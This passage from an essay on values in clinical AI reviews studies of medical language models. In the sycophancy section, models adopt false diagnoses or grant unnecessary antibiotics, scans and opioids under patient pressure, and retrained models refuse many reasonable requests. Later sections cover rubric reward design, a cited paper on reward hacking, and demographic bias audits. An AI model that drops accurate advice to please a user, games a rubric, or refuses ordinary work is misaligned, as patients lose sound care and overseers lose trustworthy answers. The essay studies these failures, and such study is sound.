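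### Burdens on others

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a 35-year-old who wants antibiotics after eight days of a blocked nose and facial pain, with no fever. The cause is a virus, so antibiotics won't help. They would also give resistant bacteria a chance to spread to other people, who have no say in the decision.

The conflict is sharper if the infection is bacterial and antibiotics would shorten a mild illness by a day. The patient can say what that day is worth to him, but not how much weight to give the people who may later catch a resistant infection. Patients' prescriptions together make a large difference, even though each patient could say that his own makes almost none. This is a good reason to settle the matter in a public guideline that applies to everyone, instead of leaving each doctor to bargain with each patient. With a kidney, the burden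 falls on an identifiable group, the others on the waiting list, which is why no patient can decide alone who gets it.

### Conscience and cost

*The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* applies a question from Plato to assisted dying: do the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or is it holy because they love it? The article argues that if a patient's wish is enough to oblige others to help her die, nothing beyond the wish can explain why helping is right, and clinicians become technicians. If she gives reasons instead, other people can assess them.

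This is a good argument against requiring every clinician to do whatever a patient asks, but it doesn't give clinicians authority over what the patient may choose or hear about. A doctor who objects to assisted dying may refuse to take part, but may not leave a legal option off the list or exaggerate its drawbacks. Software should therefore treat a clinician's objection on grounds of conscience as information about who will carry out a treatment, and not use it to rank the options. A refusal can still prevent the patient from getting the treatment if no other doctor is within reach, so the hospital or health service has to find somebody else.

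An insurer's standing is different because it comes from the people whose premiums or taxes the insurer spends. Peng and colleagues cite estimates that low-value care, which does little good or more harm than good, accounts for 10–30% of health spending. In Virginia it cost about $1.3 billion over 2020 and 2021. Money spent this way isn't available for other patients. An insurer may therefore limit what the common fund covers, under rules that its members can read and challenge, but not to increase its own profit.

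Paying for care also doesn't give an insurer authority over Clara's values or how her risks are described. An insurer that tunes a model's recommendations to save money blurs the difference between "your plan doesn't cover this" and "this isn't the best treatment for you."

### Adapting to values without agreeing with errors

In the threshold formula, a patient's values should change the benefit (B) and harm (H) of treatment, but an unsupported opinion should not change the probability of disease (p). Joe Riley's certainty that he had Richter's transformation was no reason to raise that probability, although a new symptom would have been.

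Large language models often fail to distinguish the two. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* traces it partly to training on human ratings, since a model can appear more helpful by assuming that the user is right. The article also notes that users can benefit from being able to steer a model.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would comply with requests based on a false premise. They chose 50 drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly, then made requests that treated the two names as different drugs. An example would be asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied every time, and Llama3-8B complied in 94% of cases. Llama3-70B refused most often, but in only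 21 of the 50 cases.

Those models are now old, but even they did better with simple instructions. When the prompt allowed refusal and included a reminder to recall the drug names first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. Chen and colleagues also trained two smaller models on 300 examples of refusals, after which they refused 99–100% of illogical requests about cancer drugs. But one of the retrained models complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests, and the other with only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. The sample is tiny, but refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests seems a serious drawback.

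*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on diagnosis. Each read 1,391 cases and listed its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then argued for a particular diagnosis three times without adding any symptoms. The models adopted a false diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative. That last rate was lower for the two commercial models, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the patient claimed to have a disease the researchers had invented, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, but Gemma-3-27B did half the time.

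When patients said they had a rare disease and that doctors had dismissed them in the past, the models came to agree with them in 43.0% of conversations. When patients only expressed doubt, without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis 65.0% of the time. The models seem to have been reacting to the disagreement itself.

Changing a diagnosis doesn't always make a model less accurate. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an earlier distinction between progressive sycophancy, where giving in moves a model towards the right answer, and regressive sycophancy, where it moves the model away. On the harder of the two sets of cases, the models' first diagnoses were usually wrong, so a change often lost nothing. But on the exam-style cases every model became less accurate, by 11 to 32 percentage points when the patient pressed for a plausible alternative. Manoranjan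 and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes and used patients who spoke in unusually clinical terms, so the rates in ordinary use may differ.

Deference to doctors is a problem too. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models in 1.2 million trials. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave in 7.0% of the time, and the odds were 2.6 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson. So a model that advises doctors may be least likely to correct the people whose errors it is meant to catch. The models were less likely to give in at this stage when the false claim came with an invented source, apparently because they examined the claim more closely.

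Peng and colleagues studied patients' demands for treatment rather than their beliefs about disease. They had 19 models play emergency doctors, with the relevant guidelines in their instructions, against simulated patients who pressed for something unnecessary over ten exchanges. The models agreed to antibiotics for a viral infection in 37.9% of conversations, to a CT scan for an ordinary migraine in 44.0% and to opioids for back pain in 27.2%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-5 never agreed to the antibiotics or the opioids but ordered the scan 52% of the time. Peng and colleagues suggest that models give in more readily when the harm is delayed or diffuse, as with radiation and cost.

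Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in, which shows that a model can hold firm. But none of these experiments tested whether a firm model would still change its recommendation for a patient like Clara, so a model could score perfectly by ignoring patients altogether.

### Ways to settle the conflicts

In *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, Victor and Bélisle-Pipon reviewed 115 papers and found three approaches to conflicts between values. One is to add an ethical theory. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, for instance, focuses on what people are really able to do and be, and would support offering Iris company she hasn't asked for. But a patient who rejects the theory has no reason to accept its conclusions.

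Another approach is empirical research, such as a citizens' jury, in which members of the public learn about an issue and deliberate before reaching a conclusion. This suits decisions about antibiotics and organs, where the public bears the burden, although a jury could still endorse a prejudice.

The remaining approach is to avoid the conflict through design. A value-flexible system can do this when two patients want different things for themselves, but not when both need the same kidney. A system can also look for the purpose behind a request. Somebody who demands antibiotics may mainly want pain relief, or reassurance that nothing serious is wrong, and a doctor can often provide either without a prescription. However, *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* warns that a chatbot that reassures a patient who is afraid of catching HIV from a door handle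 may reinforce the fear that therapy is meant to weaken.

Under all of these approaches, somebody still has to decide which patients' choices to question, and that can bring back the paternalism that respect for patients' values was meant to end. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Addressing Anti-Black Racism* said that bias may influence when doctors reopen a patient's decisions about emergency treatment or question a patient's capacity to decide. A participant in *Black Men's Patient–Clinician Experiences* described "an assumption that you don't know your body". If software learns whose choices to question from records of such encounters, it will most often question the patients whom doctors already believe least.

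One safeguard is to check every patient's understanding in the same way, whether or not they agree with the doctor. A program that checked only refusals might have caught Joe Riley's mistake, but it would have missed Frank's if his doctor had offered him the stent.

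## How value judgements enter a clinical model unnoticed

Software picks up people's priorities from more than the records of doctors' decisions. Suppose a hospital wants a program that flags patients who may have the same disease as Ruth and Clara. Its developers must choose whose records to use, what the program should predict, how to weigh a missed case against a false alarm, and how high a risk should set off an alert. If the program gives advice in words, somebody must also decide which answers are good and write the program's instructions. Each choice affects who gets treated, but most look like technical details, so they can pass without discussion.

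Value encoding means building value judgements into a model through such choices, intentionally or not. Yu and colleagues trace it in both the kidney equation and GPT-4. The equation is easier to start with because it is short enough for anyone to see everything in it.

### Race in the kidney equation

The equation uses the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, because measuring the rate directly is laborious. Researchers built it by finding the formula that came closest to the filtration rates they had measured in a group of people. Most of the people in the original studies were Black or White, so nobody knew how accurate the estimates would be for many other groups.

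The researchers also had to choose the formula's inputs. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting for age, sex and race, with race recorded only as Black or non-Black. Race was included because it brought the estimates closer to the measured rates. In 2020 major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment, partly because it could delay Black patients' access to transplants and partly because it treated race as a biological fact.

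Suppose the adjustment raises a Black patient's estimate by 15%, and patients can join the transplant list once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 could join today. With the adjustment, his estimate is 20.7, so he has to wait until his kidneys get worse.

A measure of average accuracy gives an error that delays a transplant no more weight than an equal error that changes nobody's treatment. A defender of the old equation could reply that the patient isn't yet ill enough if the adjusted figure is closer to the truth, but this treats closeness to the measured rate as the only thing that matters. A lower figure could also harm another Black patient, because the estimate affects drug doses and he might not get the full dose of a drug he needs. Yu and colleagues conclude that looking only at accuracy, or only at some of the outcomes, is itself a value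 judgement.

A national task force eventually recommended an equation refitted without race to balance accuracy with equity. Whether race improves the estimate is a factual question, but how much accuracy to give up for earlier access to transplants is a value judgement. Because kidneys are scarce, the public has a better claim to make that judgement than the people who fit the equation. Other specialties have made similar changes. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that in 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel advised against considering race when diagnosing lung disease, which doctors had missed disproportionately often in Black patients.

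### Cost in place of need

The race adjustment was visible in the formula. A value judgement is much harder to notice when developers unintentionally build it into a model's label, the quantity they train the model to predict, because users see only a score.

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex conditions. The help is expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year. Hospital records don't measure need directly, so developers use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy label. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Its proxy label was the patient's medical costs over the coming year.

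They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

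The algorithm could predict costs accurately and still misjudge health because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference averaged $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble with transport or childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because of this lower spending, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. To estimate the effect, the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

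They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients who received the highest scores from each.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
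| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who compared these models only on how well they predict would see modest differences, but the choice of label nearly doubles the Black share of the patients who get help.

Predicting cost was understandable. The programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms. The algorithm works for an insurer that wants to know what it will spend. As a measure of need, it has an error bias, and because the error falls mainly on one group, it also has an unfair inequality bias. Somebody who reads "high risk" on a screen can't tell whether it refers to the patient's health or to expected spending.

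Doctors could have corrected the scores when they reviewed patients, but did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the sickest patients at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The health-based label also reflects value judgements. A count of chronic conditions gives arthritis and heart failure equal weight and omits undiagnosed illness. All three labels also rely on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme.

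### Pain in place of a grade

A change of label can also bring the patient's own account into a model. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957. Obermeyer writes in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias* that the original studies were of coal miners in Lancashire and didn't mention the miners' race or sex. Black patients report more pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. One explanation in the medical literature is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for instance from stress.

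Developers would usually train software for this job to match the radiologists, but if the radiologists' scale omits some causes of pain, the software will too. A team that included Obermeyer and the computer scientist Jure Leskovec instead trained a model to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient had reported. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes a dataset of more than 35,000 knee images from over 4,000 patients, almost 20% of them Black. The researchers tested the model on 1,295 patients whose X-rays had not been used in training.

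On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only about 9% of it. Adjusting for the model's score reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43%, or 4.7 times as much. Compared with the grades, the score also accounted for twice as much of the gap in pain between lower-income patients and others, and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education.

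Ruth's doctor needed better data, and Clara's needed to ask her what she wanted. The knee study combines the two remedies because the doctors were mistaken about the patients' own experience. The radiologists' scale underestimated what was wrong in some patients' knees, an error bias that fell mainly on disadvantaged groups. Training the model on reported pain instead of the radiologists' grade removes that bias. It also represents the patients, because the measure of a bad knee is now how much it hurts the patient.

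A doctor could ask the patient about her pain but might still conclude that knee surgery wouldn't relieve it. The model adds evidence that the cause is in the knee. If the cause were elsewhere, Leskovec argues, no model could find it in an X-ray of the knee. The researchers also checked that the model wasn't just recognising patients' race or weight from the image. They then simulated a rule that made knees eligible for replacement if both pain and disease were severe. 11% of Black patients' knees qualified when the radiologists' grade was used to measure disease, and 22% when the model's score was used.

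Nobody tested whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The model also predicts individual pain poorly, explaining 16% of the variation between patients, compared with 10% for the grades. More than half of the racial gap remains, and some of it may well have causes outside the knee. UNC School of Medicine mentions the stress caused by racism as one contributor.

A doctor cannot tell from a pain score what the patient wants. Someone with a very painful knee may refuse a replacement because nobody else can look after her husband while she recovers. The model represents her pain, but not how she weighs it against her other concerns.

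### Why more records need not help

Larger datasets reduce random error. Suppose doctors in one region operate on 40% of patients with a certain condition, but only 25% would choose the operation if well informed. The region's rate estimated from a thousand records would be 40%, give or take 3 percentage points. With a hundred thousand records, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points. The larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the doctors' practice style, but that estimate is no closer to the 25% of patients who would choose the operation.

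Obermeyer and colleagues report that the maker of the care-management algorithm, after hearing of their results, repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the same data and training method but changed the label to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

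Records also show how much care people have used, which is easy to mistake for how ill they are. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a study in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury predicted stroke. These are common in the records of people who see doctors often, but have little to do with stroke. A model that relies on them may underestimate the risk for people who seldom see a doctor.

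Some of the most useful information isn't in the records. Hospitals routinely store X-rays with the radiologist's interpretation, but Obermeyer found X-rays with the patient's account of the pain much harder to get. Training a model on a million more graded X-rays would help it match the radiologists' scale more exactly, but wouldn't supply the patients' accounts.

More data helps when it covers people the original data left out. When the knee researchers trained their model without any Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did. Models trained on equally large sets that included Black patients averaged 4.9 times as much as the grades. Even the model trained without Black patients did better than the grades because it had the better label.

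Records from another place or time can introduce values that local patients don't share. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Friedman and Nissenbaum call this mismatch emergent bias, because it arises only once people use the system. Their example is educational software that rewards competition but is used by students whose culture favours cooperation. Yu and colleagues warn that a medical model can become unsuitable in the same way when a society's values change after its training.

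### Which errors count, and when to raise an alert

Once developers have data and a label, they need a way to score the model's mistakes. The simplest is to count them. For 100 patients like Ruth, each with a 15% chance of disease, a program that flags nobody makes about 15 mistakes and one that flags everybody makes about 85, so flagging nobody scores much better.

Ruth would disagree, since her values put the treatment threshold at 10%. Counting every mistake equally sets B equal to H, which raises the threshold to 50%. A developer who trains a program to make as few mistakes as possible has chosen that threshold for every patient, probably without realising it.

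Even if the risk estimates are perfect, someone has to decide when the system should act on them. In the care-management programme, the automatic cut-off at the 97th percentile meant that the hospital put forward about 3% of patients, however many could have benefited. This cut-off may be a reasonable way to ration nurses' time, but it doesn't mark the point where help stops being worthwhile.

Who counts as ill can also depend on a threshold. In one test for growth hormone deficiency, a peak above 10 is normal in the United States, while many other countries require only a peak above 7. A boy with a peak of 8 would be considered deficient in the United States but normal in those countries. Software trained on American diagnoses would apply the American threshold wherever a hospital installed it.

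### Who decides what a good answer is

A language model has no single label or threshold to inspect. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the internet. They choose which text to use and what to remove. OpenAI, for example, removed erotic content from GPT-4's training data, and anyone who does this has to decide how to distinguish erotica from sexual health advice.

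At this stage the model can continue a text but may be neither useful nor safe. Developers then hire people to write good answers for it to imitate, and others to rank its answers from best to worst. The developers train a second model to predict the rankings and use its scores as a reward, so the language model learns to produce answers people would rank highly.

A very small group can have a large influence this way. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI selected contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but 40 people can't represent everyone who may ask for medical advice. Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote Yu's article, thinks this human feedback raises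 deeper ethical questions than biased data does (*AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?*, Harvard Magazine, 2025).

Developers increasingly turn to physicians to evaluate medical advice. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers and help define what makes an answer good. In one comparison, a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than answers written by other physicians. This is good evidence that the model meets physicians' standards, but patients might have judged the answers differently.

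### Points for a good answer

Much of the physicians' feedback takes the form of rubrics, which list what an answer should and shouldn't contain, with points for each item. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 such items for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing language models. A language model usually scores the answers against the rubric.

Researchers also use rubrics to train models. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models on 4,000 of the HealthBench conversations, and *MetaRubric* (2026) started from the physicians' own criteria and point values. *ClinAlign* (2026) used rubrics that physicians had revised, while *Health-SCORE* (2026) condensed recurring principles into rubrics that work for many questions. This training makes a model more likely to give answers that earn more points.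 The points therefore act as utilities, even if the physicians who set them were only thinking about how to mark a test.

Suppose Clara asks a model which course of chemotherapy to have. The rubric gives 8 points for recommending course A, which has the better disease-free survival, 4 for explaining the side effects, and 2 for asking what matters to her. An answer that recommends A and explains the side effects gets 12 of the 14 points. An answer that asks about her work, explains the side effects and recommends B for a violinist gets 6. Even if none of the physicians thought numb hands were unimportant, training on this rubric would make the first answer more likely, and the model would come to favour survival much as Watson for Oncology did.

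Real rubrics carry less obvious priorities, such as thoroughness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 76.1% of the criteria in HealthBench concern something an answer should contain and only 22.5% something it should leave out. A model can therefore gain more by adding material than by being brief, though a frightened patient may prefer a shorter answer. Clinicians who answered the questions in *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, used 94 words on average, while models typically use 200 to 500.

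How cautious to be is another value judgement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to the AI summaries in Google's search results, and ran a separate analysis without the criteria about seeking care. Advice to see a doctor can be medically necessary, but deciding how readily to give it involves the same trade-off that the family doctor faced after his patient died, although his decision affected only his own patients.

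Commercial rules can enter as well. The Chinese platform JD Health limits the length of doctors' replies to keep them concise, and *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses consultations from the platform, turned the limit into a grading criterion. The number of points assigned to each criterion is also a value judgement. *WHBench* deducts 5 points for failing one of its safety criteria and 1 for poor formatting. Almost nobody would weight formatting above safety, but no experiment could show that the ratio should be five to one.

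*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for having people write and weight its criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from medical guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has physicians write the criteria, but links every medical claim in a criterion to a source and bars physicians with a direct conflict of interest from the final decision on that criterion. For *HealthBench Professional*, at least three physicians write and review each rubric.

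These methods are good at catching factual errors and one physician's quirks, but less good at catching priorities that the profession shares or that are already built into a guideline. A trial can show that course A keeps 5 more patients in 100 free of disease, but not that recommending it deserves 8 points. Three urologists reviewing a rubric on prostate cancer might well agree on surgery because they share the same priorities.

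Physicians can also use a rubric to protect patients' values by giving most of the points for finding out what the patient wants. OpenAI's reviewers already count it as a failure if a model doesn't ask for context it needs. *MedRealMM* accepts that several replies to the same patient may be appropriate, and its physicians remove criteria tied too closely to what the original doctor wrote. A rubric for Clara could award the 8 points for recommending whichever course suits her answer.

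### One boy, several roles

Even after this training, whoever writes a model's instructions can change its priorities. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile for his age. His growth hormone peak is 8, between the American cut-off and the other common one. He has no known mutation or illness that would explain his height, and his bones are slightly mature for his age. Treatment would mean about two years of daily injections. Side effects are rare, but he might gain little or no extra height.

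They contrast him with an 8-year-old below the 3rd percentile who has almost no growth hormone and a mutation that accounts for it. Treating that child is uncontroversial. Experts disagree about the cut-off for the 14-year-old, but at least as much of the controversy comes from how the boy, his parents, his doctor, the drug company and the insurer weigh the benefits against the harms.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the boy's case several times, changing only the role they told it to take. It recommended the hormone when acting as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientifically grounded argument for refusing to pay for it when acting as an insurance representative.

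This case shows that a scientifically respectable argument can still depend on someone's value judgements, though a single case with a model from 2023 can't show how often this happens or how far today's models would shift. The endocrinologist's answer wasn't neutral either, and leaving out the role wouldn't have made it neutral, because GPT-4 would then have fallen back on a default from its training.

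Being able to change a model's priorities is useful because it could let a program adapt to Clara. But the hospital or insurer that installs the software usually writes the instructions, and the patient rarely sees them. Kohane estimates that even a small shift, approving 3% fewer treatments across the whole health system, could redirect billions of dollars. The boy's parents, reading a well-argued refusal, could not tell that somebody had instructed the software to apply an insurer's priorities.

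## Whether decision support reduces clinician bias or passes it on

Researchers can test whether a program has learned doctors' prejudices by adapting the experiment in which Arber and colleagues showed doctors videos of patients. They give the program a case, change only the patient's identity and see whether the advice changes. If the program recommends treatment for Ruth but not for Nadia, and their records differ only in race, then race caused the difference.

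Advice should sometimes change with a patient's identity, because identity can be evidence about disease. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a patient's African descent as one reason to expect a particular kind of kidney damage. The answer lost marks on the paper's bias measure, although the reasoning was clinically appropriate.

As with Arber's doctors, a difference in advice between men and women is justified if it matches a real difference in risk. If the treatment threshold is 10%, and the same symptoms mean a 12% risk for men and an 8% risk for women, a program should recommend treatment only for the men. Identity can also affect how well a treatment works, which is part of B. Identity should not change how much a patient's life or comfort counts, and it is a poor guide to what a patient wants, which somebody can find out by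 asking.

A biased program can still pass this test. The care-management algorithm was biased but would have passed, because patients' race was not one of its inputs. A program that uses H = 1 for everybody also passes, even though it gives Clara the wrong advice.

### Changed answers and biased answers

Language models sometimes change their answers when nothing about the patient has changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study that ran the same prompts repeatedly on six models. Depending on the model, 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs of runs disagreed. For one model, the rate was 2.2% on moving patients to intensive care but 17.9% on caution with controlled drugs, a category that includes opioids. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding a phrase about the patient's identity changed 20.3% of answers, but this figure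 is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have changed if the original prompt had been run again.

When a model's answer changes with the patient's gender, the direction of the change matters as well as how often it happens. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on 9,346 emergency cases based on records from a Boston hospital. They left out pregnancy and other cases tied to one sex, swapped the patient's gender and first name, and asked each model how urgent the case was. The answer changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Nemotron-3-Super changed most often, but it rated the woman as less urgent about as often as the man, so its main fault is inconsistency, which harms both men and women. DeepSeek-V3.1's main fault is bias, since it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man.

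Hiding the patient's name, age and gender cut Gemini-3-Flash's rate of changed answers from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the rate that repeated runs alone produce. Its agreement with human triage fell only slightly. But age is often medically relevant. When Young and Matthews hid only the name and gender, DeepSeek still rated women as less urgent 1.25 times as often as it did men.

### The 1.7 million answers

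Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much broader test in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The recommendations covered urgency, further tests, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

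According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the AI models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They more often recommended CT and MRI scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients.

In an earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), the size of these effects varied by type of decision. Omar, Soffer and colleagues analysed 432,000 answers to 500 cases. They put each answer on a scale from 0 to 100% and compared each group's average with that of patients with no label. Depending on the model, the typical gap was 0.7–2.3% for urgency, 0.3–1.2% for further tests and 2.2–25.0% for mental health assessment.

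One of the cases was a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. Most of the models recommended a mental health assessment if the case labelled the patient gay, bisexual or transgender, but not if it gave no label. They also recommended one if the patient was labelled heterosexual, so they seem to have reacted partly to any mention of sexuality. A patient without a label is therefore not a neutral comparison. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) found that even a form with race and sex marked "not stated" changed some models' answers.

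Omar and colleagues think the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ and homeless patients more often than the higher rates of depression in these groups could justify. Two physicians found no clinical reason for an assessment in the cases where most models had changed their advice. It is harder to judge whether the models were right to recommend hospital admission more often for homeless patients, since somebody with pneumonia and no home has nowhere to recover. The recommendations may reflect this, or merely an association between homelessness and severe illness.

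The researchers also challenged GPT-4o about 40 of its mental health recommendations, and it reversed 24. These reversals are weak evidence that bias shaped the original answers, because Manoranjan and colleagues found that models often back down when a user merely expresses doubt.

### Tests of newer models

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found it no better than GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o had recommended it in 41–73% of cases for similar groups.

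Several 2026 tests of race and sex found much smaller effects or none. Young and Matthews gave 17 models six cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by clinicians, varying the patient's race (four groups) and sex. The prompt either stated the patient's identity or implied it through a name, in case an explicit label suppresses bias. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main panel was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and pain ratings were equivalent to within one point out of ten. The results for opioids were less precise, and the data from a smaller study of four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

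The choice of model mattered far more. The White male comparison patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. Saravi and colleagues found something similar when they gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Race and sex shifted the recommendations by less than 6% of one step on the scales used, while the models agreed on the diagnosis at a rate close to chance.

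A study can also find "no significant difference" because it was too small to detect one. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 answers from OpenAI's health tool for consumers. The tool underestimated the urgency of 17.0% of Black patients' cases and 14.3% of White patients'. The true difference could be anything from 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. Remarks by family or friends that made light of the symptoms had a clearer effect. In borderline cases, 13.3% of answers shifted when these remarks were included, compared with 3.3% when they were not. The words "heart failure" in a triage note seem to have anchored emergency doctors in a similar way.

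These results don't contradict those of Omar and colleagues, who found the largest effects for sexuality, gender identity and housing in decisions about mental health. The pain study varied only race and sex and asked about pain. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is biased therefore has to test it on the patient groups and decisions it will be used for.

Further training can make a model less sensitive to identity. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on children's emergency cases, adding one detail at a time, such as the family's insurance or need for an interpreter. The details changed 16.02% of one small model's answers before the researchers trained it on triage cases, and 5.27% afterwards. Larger models and models built for medicine were not consistently better.

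However, nurses had assigned the urgency scores in the training cases, and Aljohani and colleagues cite studies in which such scores differed by race, language and insurance. If nurses underrate the urgency of a complaint that is especially common among uninsured children, a model could learn to ignore the word "uninsured" and still underrate that complaint. The swap test would then show an improvement even though the children would wait just as long.

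### Doctors who see the advice

The doctors who use these programs are also biased. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* tested two chatbots in 2023 on 19 cases that earlier studies had given to clinicians. Both the clinicians' and the chatbots' answers varied with the patient's identity. So a program with some bias could still improve care if it is less biased than the doctor, or make care worse if it sways a doctor who was being fair.

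In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw a White man, and the others saw a Black woman. Both actors spoke the same script. The physicians answered four questions and could change their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice. For two questions, they all saw the same prepared advice, and for the other two they could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked.

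| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man (25 doctors) | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman (25 doctors) | 63% | 80% |

The doctors were clearly willing to change their minds. At first, only 12% answered the opening question correctly, by choosing to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. But nobody answered a second time without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from the chance to think again.

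The study shows much less about bias. An earlier experiment with the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers, but in this study the doctors did better from the start when the patient was the Black woman. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have been more careful because a researcher was watching. Each group saw only one actor, so the difference could also reflect that actor's performance.

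Accuracy rose by 18 points in both groups, which Goh and colleagues take to mean that the advice did not introduce or worsen bias. But each group had only 25 doctors, so the comparison is imprecise. For example, if the improvement typically varied from doctor to doctor by 0.8 of a question, the data would be compatible with a true difference between the groups' improvements of about 11 percentage points in either direction. The existing accuracy gap barely changed, from 16 points to 15, so better advice can reduce errors in both groups without making them more equal.

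GPT-4's suggestions in this trial did not depend on the patient's race or sex, so the trial tested whether doctors used even-handed advice equally across patients. It did not test whether they would resist biased advice.

### Recommendations and flags

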